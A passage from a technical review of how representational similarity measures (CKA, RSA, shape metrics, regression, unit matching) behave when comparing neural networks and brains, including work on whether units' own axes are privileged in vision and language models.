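How much a weak feature affects the score depends on the measure. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, calculated what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a dataset. If λᵢ is the variance of component i, and noise replaces component k, the scores between the original and the altered data are approximately

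CKA = Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Riemannian shape (cosine) = Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

Two systems can have a near-perfect CKA even when one has lost a feature that the other uses. Suppose a system has only two features, an easy one with a variance of 10 and a hard one with a variance of 1. A copy that has lost the hard feature completely still gets a CKA of 100/101, or 0.99. The shape cosine is 10/11, or 0.91, which becomes 0.73 when converted to an angle and rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

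### Data made to score well

Cloos and colleagues also tested how high a similarity score can go before the data must contain the variables an animal needs for its task. For each of five sets of recordings from monkeys, they started with an artificial dataset of random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to the recordings. Along the way, they checked how accurately a linear decoder could read those variables from the artificial data.

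In two of the experiments, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and attended to either the colour or the motion, and the decoder had to tell which. For the recordings from prefrontal cortex, Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which the decoder's accuracy had risen 90 per cent of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real data. This score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also varied between datasets. With the rescaled shape angle, about 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recordings, but recordings from the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, required more than 0.8.

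For the frontal eye field, even scores close to 1 on CKA or on ordinary regression without held-out data did not guarantee that the artificial data contained the decoded information, because the decoder still did worse on it than on the recordings. Ridge regression tested on held-out conditions had the same problem at some penalty strengths. By optimising two measures together, the researchers found that a shape score of 0.9 ensured a score above 0.9 on ordinary regression, but a regression score of 0.9 was compatible with a wide range of shape scores.

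These artificial data did not come from a brain or a trained network. A network that performs the monkeys' task must contain the task variables somewhere, so the experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee the presence of those variables, but gives little evidence of how often high-scoring real models lack them. The warning applies most directly to models trained to match brain data, because that training also rewards a high score whether or not the model can do the task.

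### One function, many hidden layers

The opposite error is easiest to study in linear networks, where researchers can describe every solution to a task exactly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, which turn an input x into a hidden response W₁x and an output W₂W₁x. The second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden responses and keep the output the same, but the map generally changes the geometry of those responses unless it is a rotation.

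Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution. All four reach the lowest possible error on the training data, but three also keep some other quantity as small as possible. In the table, H holds the hidden responses to the training inputs.

| Type of solution | What else it minimises | Geometry of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost unrestricted |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the whole input–output map | Almost unrestricted |
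| Minimum representation norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

The two-unit example shows why small weights make the geometry unique. Suppose a network receives the two numbers for each image in the original response matrix and must reproduce them as its output. If the hidden units pass the numbers on unchanged, each layer has two weights of 1, and the squared weights add up to 4. If the hidden layer is rotated by 45 degrees, the total is still 4. Tripling the hidden house unit's response requires weights of 1 and 3 in the first layer and 1 and 1/3 in the second, for a total of 11.1. All three networks compute the same function and are least-squares solutions, but only the original and its rotations have the minimum weight norm, and these share one RDM.

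Without such a restriction, the hidden patterns can be arranged in almost any way. Braun and colleagues took a network that had learned where a set of items belonged in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant, while keeping the outputs correct. In the solution with the minimum representation norm, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar hidden patterns. Minimizing the weight norm gives a different geometry, which also depends on the similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with a geometry determined by the norm it minimizes, and still not match perfectly.

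Braun and colleagues next moved networks at random among solutions of the same type. The RSA score between two least-squares networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function, while the score between two minimum-norm networks stayed constant. Linear predictivity also depended more on the type of solution than on the function. When the two networks computed different functions, least-squares networks were the best predictors. They also carried input information irrelevant to their task, which the regression could use.

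The same networks can produce the first error too. If only W₂ changes, the network computes a different function while every hidden response stays the same. In the example, the output could become the difference between the face and house signals. Any comparison of the hidden layer before and after the change, even one that matches units one-to-one, would give a perfect score.

### Neurons with no effect on the output

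Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the analysis to networks with an activation function. They study parameter symmetries, which are changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same for every possible input. All the symmetries they consider affect the hidden layer in just three ways: they add neurons, duplicate them or rescale them. (Each also has a reverse, such as removing an added neuron.)

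Their example is a task called XOR. The network receives two numbers, each either −1 or 1, and has to report whether they differ. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons from different random starting weights, and 296 reached their target error. Nearly all of these used one of six solutions, which fall into two families of three. This table shows the hidden responses for one solution from each family:

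| Input | Do the numbers differ? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | No | (0, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
| (1, −1) | Yes | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | Yes | (1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | No | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

Network A's hidden neurons respond only when the numbers differ, and network B's respond only when they are the same. Both networks answer all four cases correctly, but the correlation between their Euclidean RDMs is −0.79. One could object that A and B compute slightly different functions, because their outputs differ on other inputs.

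A small change to network A meets this objection. We add copies of B's two hidden neurons to A, make their responses ten times as large, and set their outgoing weights to zero. A's output is unchanged for every input, yet the correlation between its RDM and B's rises from −0.79 to more than 0.99, because the large responses of the added neurons dominate the distances.

Regression can now predict B's neurons perfectly from A's. It is harder to get a high score from unit matching, because correlations ignore the size of the responses. The average matched correlation rises only from −0.33 to 0.33, because half of A's neurons still have no counterpart in B. But if we add nine copies of each of B's neurons to A instead of one, the average reaches 0.87.

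Theiss and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks with one hidden layer and ReLU or a similar activation function. They correlate tables of inner products between patterns instead of tables of distances. Widening a network expands the range of scores it could have while computing the same function, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. With high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, and no more stimuli than input values, this maximum range usually covers almost everything from −1 to 1 for any reference data. For a set of 92 photographs, 4,185 extra hidden neurons would be enough to reach it. A network's score against brain data could therefore be close to 1 or close to −1 without any difference in what the network computes.

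As in linear networks, choosing the smallest weights can make the geometry unique. Neurons with no effect on the output disappear, and each remaining feature affects the geometry according to how much it contributes to the output. This works only under certain conditions, which all six XOR solutions meet. Yamins and Nayebi use the same division between task-linked and redundant features in their theory of hard tasks.

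### Shifted tuning curves

Equivalent systems can also get low scores for reasons other than redundant neurons. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers stimuli that are all equally important, such as directions around a circle. Its simplest model has four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, with negative values set to zero. The comparison below is between a code with preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and one with all four shifted by 45 degrees.

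| | Original | Shifted by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Response pattern for 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| Response pattern for 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Distance between 0° and 90° | 1.41 | 1 |
| Distance between 0° and 180° | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the original code, all four directions are equally far apart, but after the shift, neighbouring directions are closer together than opposite ones. Unlike the shift of Kriegeskorte and Wei's two sine-wave neurons, this one is not a rotation of the response space, because negative responses become zero.

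Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the two codes support equal performance on any task that treats all directions alike, as long as the readout can shift too. The result also holds for common kinds of neural noise. It fails when particular directions matter, for example when an animal needs to know whether something is upright.

The effect may be small in large populations. For broadly tuned neurons like these, the similarity between two patterns can change by at most (2/n) tan(π/n), where n is the number of neurons and a multiple of four. This limit is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and less than 0.001 for 100. With narrower tuning, the effect can remain substantial even in large populations. Training can also leave a network with few distinct neurons. In some of the simulations, gradient descent lined up 15 hidden neurons along four directions. In others, a penalty on activity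 silenced all but four neurons.

The same thing happens with images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. The hidden neurons developed tuning for the angle of rotation, with a different shift in each network. The more the shifts of two networks differed, the lower the CKA between them (r = −0.91). The shift was almost unrelated to how accurately a network reproduced the images (r = 0.03). A measure could allow for such shifts, but only if the researcher knew which symmetries the stimuli have, which is much harder to work out for natural scenes than for a rotating character.

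### Better stimuli, rival models and interventions

Defenders of these comparisons can address confounds with better stimuli. A dark photograph of a face, for example, would distinguish a unit that responds to faces from one that responds to brightness. Dujmović and colleagues recommend more varied images and experiments that manipulate one suspected feature at a time. They also recommend images about which candidate models make conflicting predictions, called "controversial stimuli", which Kriegeskorte helped to develop. But more varied images don't solve the problem of redundant neurons. Theiss and colleagues show that one ReLU network can come arbitrarily close to a perfect match with another on any set of stimuli, even if the two compute different functions.

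Another reply is that nobody should interpret a single score on its own. Researchers can compare several models representing different hypotheses, such as an RDM based on brightness and another based on shape. Dujmović and colleagues consider this a good use of RSA because the researcher knows what each RDM contains. The comparison works less well when the candidates are all deep networks, since these may share the same easy features. *Representation biases* suggests this could help explain why networks with very different designs match the brain about equally well.

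Defenders can also say that many of the counterexamples are contrived. Ordinary training does not arrange hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant, and the results of Braun and colleagues suggest why brains might avoid such solutions. They found that resistance to noise in the weights requires a particular geometry, although good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs do not. In a linear network, the expected error from noisy weights grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² and is lowest for the solution with the minimum representation norm. The pattern was similar in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits. Networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless neurons made the same predictions as the originals but lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to their weights. If connections in the brain are noisy too, evolution and learning may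 favour solutions whose geometry reflects the task.

This is a good answer to the elephant and to the neurons with no outgoing weights. It does not answer the bias towards easy features, which appeared in networks trained in the usual way. It also does not explain away the shifted tuning curves, because the penalty on activity did not favour one shift over another.

Causal tests can show more about computation than any similarity score, because they change the activity and measure the effect on behaviour. In the enlarged version of network A, silencing the neurons copied from B would have no effect, while silencing the two original neurons would stop the network from solving the task. In a brain, however, researchers have to decide which activity to alter, and they often choose it with the same methods that miss weak signals. *Representation biases* adds that a strong intervention on one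 feature can overwhelm the others, making that feature appear to be the only one that matters.

The paper therefore recommends describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. If someone had found only the easy feature in the two-task network, they could change it and the network would still answer the hard question correctly, which would show that the analysis had missed another feature. This check is simple for a network with two outputs, but an animal's behaviour is much harder to list in full.

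## Whether a system's own axes are special

Matching units one by one makes sense only if the two systems have similar units. Researchers can test this by rotating one system's axes and checking whether its units then match the other system's less well.

### The rotation test

Khosla and Williams take response matrices X and Y from two systems given the same stimuli. They draw a random rotation Q and calculate the unit-matching score between XQ^α and Y as α goes from 0 to 1. At 0 the first system has its native axes, and at 1 its axes are random. Any rotation consists of turns within separate planes, and α scales the angle of each turn, so a 90-degree turn becomes a 45-degree turn when α is 0.5. The test excludes reflections because they cannot be applied gradually. RSA with Euclidean distances gives the same score at every α, so any change in unit matching must come from the axes.

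A flat curve means that the native axes match the other system no better than random ones do, as we would expect if axes are arbitrary. A falling curve means that the native axes are privileged. To find out how privileged they are, de Varda and colleagues also search for the rotation of X that best matches Y. If the native axes do as well as this optimum, they are fully canonical, meaning that no other axes would match Y better. If they beat random axes but fall short of the optimum, they are partially canonical.

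The two-unit system can illustrate all three quantities. Suppose we compare it with a copy of itself whose axes are rotated. We pair each original unit with the unit in the copy that has the highest absolute correlation with it, then average these absolute correlations.

| Angle between the two systems' axes | Native axes | Average over random rotations | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
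| 15° | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1 |

When the copy is rotated by 15 degrees, its axes are partially canonical. At 45 degrees they match the originals worse than random axes do, because that is the furthest they can get from the originals. Random rotations score well here only because, with two axes, a rotated axis is never more than 45 degrees from an original one. With 1,000 uncorrelated units of equal strength, a unit's best match after a random rotation would typically correlate with it at only about 0.11.

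The size of the drop therefore depends on more than how special the axes are. If one pattern of responses dominated a layer, all its units would have nearly the same tuning before and after a rotation, and the curve would be almost flat. It would also be flat if the two systems had nothing in common. A flat curve is good evidence of arbitrary axes only when the systems share much content that varies along many dimensions. For the same reasons, a small drop in one kind of network is not directly comparable to a large drop in another.

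### Systems that see and hear

Khosla and Williams first ran the test on convolutional networks that classify small photographs. They compared copies of ResNet20 trained from different random starting weights and found that the matching score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both an early and a late layer. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, which has a different architecture, and networks trained on different sets of photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. The axes were similar across networks, though far from identical.

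*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives a reason not to overstate this agreement. Researchers can sometimes reorder the units of one trained network so that averaging its weights with another's produces a network that still works well, which suggests that the two networks differ mainly in the order of their units. However, the paper reports that this effect disappears in individual neurons. The two results are compatible because a unit can resemble its counterpart more than a random mixture would and still be a poor substitute for it.

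Khosla and colleagues (preprint 2024; *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) extended the question to brains. They used several types of neural data from different brain systems, along with deep convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They paired units by semi-matching and scored the pairs on new stimuli. Axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks, as long as the network had been trained on the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of these sensory systems came close to the best possible rotation, much closer than those of language models do.

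Khosla and colleagues also report that the native axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream areas, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The two-unit system shows how the native axes could require fewer active neurons. In the original system, a face or a house on its own activates one unit, while after the 45-degree rotation it activates both. The rotated system uses fewer units only when a face and a house appear together, which activates one unit instead of two. Axes that follow separate features therefore require less activity if most images contain few of those features at once.

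These advantages could explain why a brain would keep such axes, but the networks had no need to save wiring. The agreement between networks must come from something else, such as the way they compute or learn.

Vision transformers seemed to be an exception, because earlier work had found no privileged axes in their residual stream, the running total of their layers' outputs. No activation function acts on the stream's individual units, so, apart from some complications with normalisation, the weights that read from it and write to it could compensate for any rotation. Language models have the same kind of residual stream, so there was good reason to expect its axes to be arbitrary too.

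### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were versions of Mamba, a different architecture. They measured the residual stream after each layer and averaged its activity over the words in a sentence. They left out the first token and any final punctuation because these often produced enormous activations that inflated the results.

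They first used 627 sentences to compare a small model, Pythia-160M, with the 11 others and with a second copy trained from a different random start. The average matching score was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after rotation to random ones. Rotation lowered the score for all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021, or about 8 per cent. The two copies of Pythia matched each other best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture seems to make two models more alike overall without making their axes agree more closely.

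The second comparison used fMRI responses from nine people who read the same sentences in one or both of two experiments. The researchers used the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that they located separately in each person. They rotated the language model, kept the voxels fixed, and predicted each voxel from the model unit that matched it best. They kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test data, because neighbouring sentences share content and fMRI signals change slowly.

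A random rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (17 per cent) in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27 per cent) in the second. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. The correlations are small partly because the voxels are noisy. Even among the most reliable fifth of voxels, a voxel's responses in two sessions correlated at only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. But averaging three sessions, as the researchers could for most people, would raise the ceiling on these correlations to roughly 0.5, so they are also small because a single unit of a language model predicts a voxel poorly.

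The third comparison tested whether the axes line up with linguistic features that people can name. This is a different sense of "privileged", because two models could share axes that mean nothing to people. A unit doesn't have to represent only one thing to line up with a feature, since a unit that responds to many unrelated inputs can still track that feature more closely than a random direction does.

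| Linguistic feature | Gain of native over random axes | Models with a gain | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences (12 tests) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| How strongly a word relates to each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
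| Pleasantness, arousal and sense of control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The average gain was also positive in all 12 grammar tests, though it was statistically significant in only eight. Gains tended to be larger for tests involving word forms, such as subject-verb agreement, than for tests of sentence structure alone.

### Why "partially canonical"

The best rotation scored higher than the native axes for all 12 models in every comparison, and the gap was large for comparisons with other models and with linguistic features. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". Studying single units would be no better than studying random directions if the axes were fully arbitrary, while a researcher could describe the representation one unit at a time and lose little if they were fully canonical.

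The optimum is a demanding standard for linguistic features because there are only 23 target variables across all the feature tests, and each model has hundreds of units or more. A rotation can often give each variable its own axis, so the optimal score may be close to what a decoder using every unit could achieve. De Varda and colleagues had fitted a separate rotation for each test, which could have been an unfair advantage because the native axes are the same in every test. They ruled this out by fitting a single rotation to all the tests together, which scored almost the same.

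For the brain data, the native axes come closer to the optimum. When the researchers included all the language-selective voxels, they obtained these scores:

| Experiment | Random axes | Native axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, agreement on the native axes is about a third of the way from agreement on random axes to agreement on optimal ones. That is a substantial share of the agreement that depends on the choice of axes, even though a difference of 0.007 or 0.011 seems negligible.

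All 12 models showed a gain, which is strong evidence that the effect is not zero. If gains and losses were equally likely and the results were independent, this would happen once in 4,096 times. The results are not independent, because models in the same family have similar designs and training data, and every model-to-model comparison includes Pythia-160M. The agreement across Mamba and transformers, and across brains and linguistic features, is more convincing than the count.

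The effect also held under most changes to the analysis. At four depths in the models, the gain was positive for all eight targets, and 28 of these 32 results were significant. But the gain in the second brain experiment became marginal when the researchers took the sign of each correlation into account, as Khosla and colleagues had, instead of ignoring it as in the main analysis. The researchers traced this to the largest version of GPT-2, whose units in late layers all share one direction with the same sign. A random rotation gives this direction a mixture of signs, which makes it easier to find a unit that matches a given voxel.

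Even a small effect is enough to refute the claim that rotation never changes anything about a language model's representation. But it gives little support for replacing geometric comparisons with unit matching in these models, because most of the information about the linguistic features lies along directions that don't align closely with any single unit.

De Varda and colleagues suggest that language might lie towards one end of a spectrum, with vision and hearing at the other. A language model has to use the same units for grammar, meaning and reasoning, which could favour units that respond to mixtures of features. However, the language and vision studies also differ in the kind of network and where in it researchers measured. The strongest results come from convolutional networks, whose activation functions act on single units, while the language results come from residual streams, where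 no activation function does. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring residual streams in image models, and units with activation functions in language models.

### What activation functions can explain

Activation functions are the most obvious candidate for the source of privileged axes. ReLU, for example, leaves the pattern (1, 0) unchanged, shortens (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0), and maps (−1, 0) to (0, 0), although all three patterns have the same length. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) proposes the hypothesis that functions that treat directions differently, including some normalisation steps, make certain directions distinct, and that training then arranges a network's representations around them.

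*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this by examining how a network's response patterns are distributed across directions. The patterns tended to line up with the directions that the activation function singles out, which are not always the axes of individual units. The paper concludes that activation functions directly cause privileged axes. This explains why some directions in a single network are special, but not why two networks should have similar tuning along them, since either network could represent any feature along any special axis.

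The task may determine which features go on a system's own axes. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this for small networks that solve hard tasks. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether a network performs better when it adopts the same axes as another. The researchers trained 180 image classifiers, 100 copies of AlexNet and 80 of a smaller convolutional network, and also rewarded them for either matching the units in one layer of a reference network or differing from them. For every layer, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate than those that differed from it, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

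The experiment supports the idea that some axes are better for a task than others, but it doesn't isolate the effect of axes. The reward was based on soft matching, which depends on the content of a representation as well as its axes. A network can lower its soft-matching score by rotating the reference's features or by failing to represent them, and failing to represent them would reduce accuracy even if axes were irrelevant. A network rewarded for matching a trained reference also receives information about a good solution. A cleaner test would reward some networks for matching the reference and others for matching a rotated version of it, because both targets would have the same geometry.

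### Special axes without activation functions

The language-model results are hard to explain by activation functions alone, because de Varda and colleagues measured a part of the network where no such function acts on single units. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found something similar in image models. They predicted one person's fMRI responses to photographs from all the units in a layer, kept only the units with the largest regression weights, and refitted the regression. If a small group of units predicts the voxels almost as well as the whole layer, the information relevant to the brain is concentrated in those units.

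They repeated this after rotating the layer in two ways. The first, a random rotation, showed how much concentration to expect by chance. The second used the layer's principal components as axes, which packs as much variance as possible into the first few. In some vision transformers, the native axes concentrated the information as much as the principal components did, even though these layers have no activation function at their output. Other models showed little concentration.

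Vision transformers trained to match images with captions, or trained without labels, had more specialised units than those trained to classify labelled photographs. A negative result for one set of vision transformers may not hold for others. However, Robinson and Bonner's study used only one person's data, and it measured how concentrated the information was, not whether the same tuning recurs in another system. The training methods may also differ in the images they use, so we can't be sure that the learning objective caused the difference.

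Robinson and Bonner point to the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. Ordinary gradient descent does not favour any axes. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 1), gradient descent changes them in the ratio 4 to 1, and it takes the same step if the weights are described along rotated axes. Adam, a common optimiser for large networks, divides each weight's change by a running average of how large that weight's gradients have been, so a steady gradient of (4, 1) changes both weights equally.

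If we describe the same two weights along axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, 3.54), and Adam again moves equally far along both new axes. In the original coordinates, this step is in the direction (1, 0), so only the first weight changes. Adam's path therefore depends on the axes, even in a network whose structure treats all axes alike.

Like an activation function, Adam can make the native axes different from others without giving two networks the same tuning. De Varda and colleagues suggest how it might still contribute to shared tuning in transformers. Each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP, whose units have activation functions and send their outputs into the residual stream. If Adam leads a residual unit to take most of its input from a few MLP units, it may inherit their tuning. If different models develop similar MLP units, their residual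 units will then be similar too. Activation functions would thus affect tuning even in layers that have none. No one has yet tested whether the most privileged residual units are the ones that receive their input from a few privileged MLP units.

Evidence from training suggests that the advantage of native axes arises through learning. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points during training, for five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Before training, the average advantage of native axes over random ones was only 0.003, which is not significantly different from zero. By the end, it was 0.014. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the advantage was still growing when training stopped. The activation functions were there from the start, so they cannot produce the effect without training.

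This advantage of native axes grew steadily during training, even though the raw unit-matching scores in all but the smallest size rose early, fell, and then partly recovered. In the two largest sizes, the models' RSA similarity kept rising throughout, so a researcher who tracked only the geometry would have missed the fall in unit matching.

### Reading a feature from a few units

Training may also favour axes that let later stages of a network read each feature from a few units. To test for this pattern, de Varda and colleagues trained a linear readout for each linguistic feature and measured how unevenly it weighted the units. Their measure, kurtosis, is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. It is about 0 for weights drawn from a normal distribution and about 95 when one weight out of 100 is 1 and the others are 0. In all 12 models, the readout weights were more concentrated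 on a few units with the native axes than after random rotations.

Concentrated readouts could reduce interference. If features use different units, a model can more easily keep them apart when it represents several at once, and it can change how it handles one during learning without disturbing the others. But a model with more features than units cannot give each feature its own axis, which may be why the axes are only partially canonical.

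De Varda and colleagues did not test whether concentrated readouts reduce interference, so the concentration might be a by-product of the optimiser or the activation functions, with no influence on which axes the model learns. An experiment that rewarded or penalised concentrated readouts during training could distinguish these possibilities.

### Voxels and clusters of neurons

None of these explanations applies directly to voxels. If voxel axes are consistent across people, it may be because neurons with similar tuning sit close together. In the auditory cortex, for example, *End-to-end topographic auditory models replicate signatures of human auditory cortex* (2025) describes distinct clusters for speech and music. A voxel inside a speech cluster will respond to speech in anyone who has such a cluster.

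Clustering is necessary for this result. If neurons with different tuning were scattered at random, each voxel would contain a mixture of them, and voxel axes would be about as arbitrary as rotated ones, however selective the individual neurons were. Privileged voxel axes are evidence that people's brains group neurons in similar ways, but they don't show that the neurons themselves have privileged axes. In the rotated two-unit system, one unit carries the face signal minus the house signal, and the other carries their sum. A voxel that adds the two units' signals responds only to faces, although neither unit does.

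Smoothing makes this more likely. The voxels in De Varda and colleagues' fMRI data were 2 millimetres wide, and standard processing had blurred the data over about 4 millimetres, so each voxel's measurement also includes activity from its neighbours.

The objection is weaker against their main conclusion, though, because they rotated the language models, not the voxels. If the models' axes were arbitrary, rotating them would make no difference on average, whether the voxels reflected single neurons, clusters or random mixtures. The drop after rotation is therefore evidence that the models' axes are special with respect to something in the brain's responses, but it doesn't show whether that something exists at the scale of neurons or only of clusters. The objection is stronger against comparisons between people, because the claim there is about the brain's own axes.

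Electrodes inside the brain avoid the blurring of fMRI, but not all the evidence from them favours individual axes. *Invariant inter subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* used recordings from 244 sites in the higher visual areas of 19 patients. The distances between response patterns were more consistent across people than any other coding scheme it compared. Tuning could be less consistent than these distances and still recur more often than chance, so the result does not show that the axes are arbitrary. Individual tuning was also at a disadvantage, because doctors place electrodes where each patient's treatment requires, and a site in one patient may have no counterpart in another. A more decisive test would apply the rotation method to large recordings of single neurons from the same area in several animals, and compare the drop with the one for voxels.

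## Whether the choice of measure changes the conclusion

Evidence on one long-running question suggests that different measures rank models in different orders, and that the dispute about axes therefore matters in practice. The question is whether vision models become more like the brain as they get better at classifying images, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews the answers. Brain-Score, which uses regression for its neural scores, rose with accuracy and then levelled off among the most accurate models. In work based on RSA, neither model size nor architecture significantly improved the match with people's similarity judgments, and one RSA study found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well.

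These studies differ in their data as well as their measures, so the measures may not be the reason their conclusions differ. A fairer test applies several measures to the same responses. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) explains that researchers may need only one of two measures if they agree closely, but that measures that disagree can rank models very differently. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite work by Ansh Soni and colleagues as evidence that the choice of measure can greatly change which models seem closest to the brain.

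### Eight measures, nineteen networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, applied eight measures to 19 image models, including convolutional networks, transformers and untrained versions of four architectures. They mainly compared the models' second-to-last layers and repeated the comparison on 20 sets of images, such as silhouettes, faces and flowers.

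The first test was how well each measure could tell groups of models apart. The statistic, d′, is the gap between the scores of same-group pairs and different-group pairs, in standard deviations. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks very clearly, with an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Soft matching was the best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. Procrustes distance and soft matching could therefore give different answers about whether two trained networks with different architectures are alike.

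Bo and colleagues used behaviour to decide which distinctions matter. They trained a linear readout on each network's responses to classify images, then compared the networks' confidence, their confusions between categories and the particular images they got wrong. These behavioural comparisons largely agreed with one another (an average correlation of 0.85, against 0.58 for the representational measures). All of them separated trained from untrained networks, but they hardly distinguished between architectures. The geometric measures followed behaviour most closely:

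| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Bo and colleagues think linear predictivity does poorly because it is too flexible. A trained network can predict an untrained network's responses well, even though the two behave very differently.

However, the test favours geometric measures, because the behaviour comes from linear readouts of a whole layer, and Harvey and colleagues had shown that geometry determines how well such readouts agree on average. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a readout limited to a few units could give different results. The untrained networks may also account for part of the correlation. They behave differently from the trained ones, so a measure that separates the two groups will correlate with behaviour even if it captures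 little of how the trained networks differ from one another.

Behaviour is also an incomplete standard for judging a measure of internal activity. Klabunde and colleagues argue that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the difference. But networks that behave alike can differ internally. A measure that correctly detects such a difference scores lower on this test, and soft matching's sensitivity to architecture may be an example of this.

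The best measure depends on the standard used to judge it. When Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judged measures by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex, first-order measures gave the most consistent results across individuals. These measures relate the responses themselves instead of comparing tables of similarities.

Counting how many measures agree doesn't show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of measure. *Mind over metrics*, in The Transmitter, points out that many popular measures are closely related. Bo and colleagues found that measures built on stimulus-by-stimulus tables formed one cluster, and linear predictivity and semi-matching formed another. RSA and CKA both use such tables, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a conclusion would hold under a different measure.

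### Three visual pathways

The choice of measure also affects how researchers understand the layout of the visual system. Beyond the early visual areas, the human visual cortex has three main pathways. The ventral stream is important for recognising objects, the dorsal stream for guiding actions, and the lateral stream for perceiving motion and social interactions. When researchers use regression to predict brain responses from networks trained only to classify objects, the predictions are about equally good in all three. Either the pathways are more alike than their functions suggest, or regression is not sensitive to their differences.

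Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, developed a measure called Sparse Component Alignment (SCA) to find out. They used fMRI data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had each seen 10,000 images, 1,000 of them common to all four. SCA has four steps:

1. Approximate the response matrix D as a product RW. R gives the response of each of 20 components to each image, and W gives the weight of each component in each voxel. Neither may contain negative numbers, and the method favours solutions in which most numbers are close to zero.
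2. Make a table of all pairs of images. Enter 1 if the same component responds most strongly to both images, and 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat the first two steps 50 times, because the algorithm has a random element, and average the tables. An entry of 0.8 means that the two images shared a dominant component in 40 of the 50 runs.
4. Do the same for a network, and correlate its table with the brain's.

Suppose there are only two components, one for faces and one for houses. A portrait produces responses of (2, 0), a portrait with a small house in the background (2, 1), and a house (0, 2). SCA gives the pair of portraits a 1 because the face component dominates both, and it gives each portrait paired with the house a 0. RSA would also capture the slight difference between the portraits, which SCA leaves out.

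Like RSA, SCA compares tables of stimuli, but its scores depend on the axes. A rotation Q of the voxel axes changes RW to RWQ. The rotated weights WQ will usually include negative numbers, but SCA requires non-negative weights, so it must use different components. In simulations, SCA scores fell as Marvi and colleagues rotated the data by larger angles or in more planes, while RSA scores between the rotated and original data stayed high.

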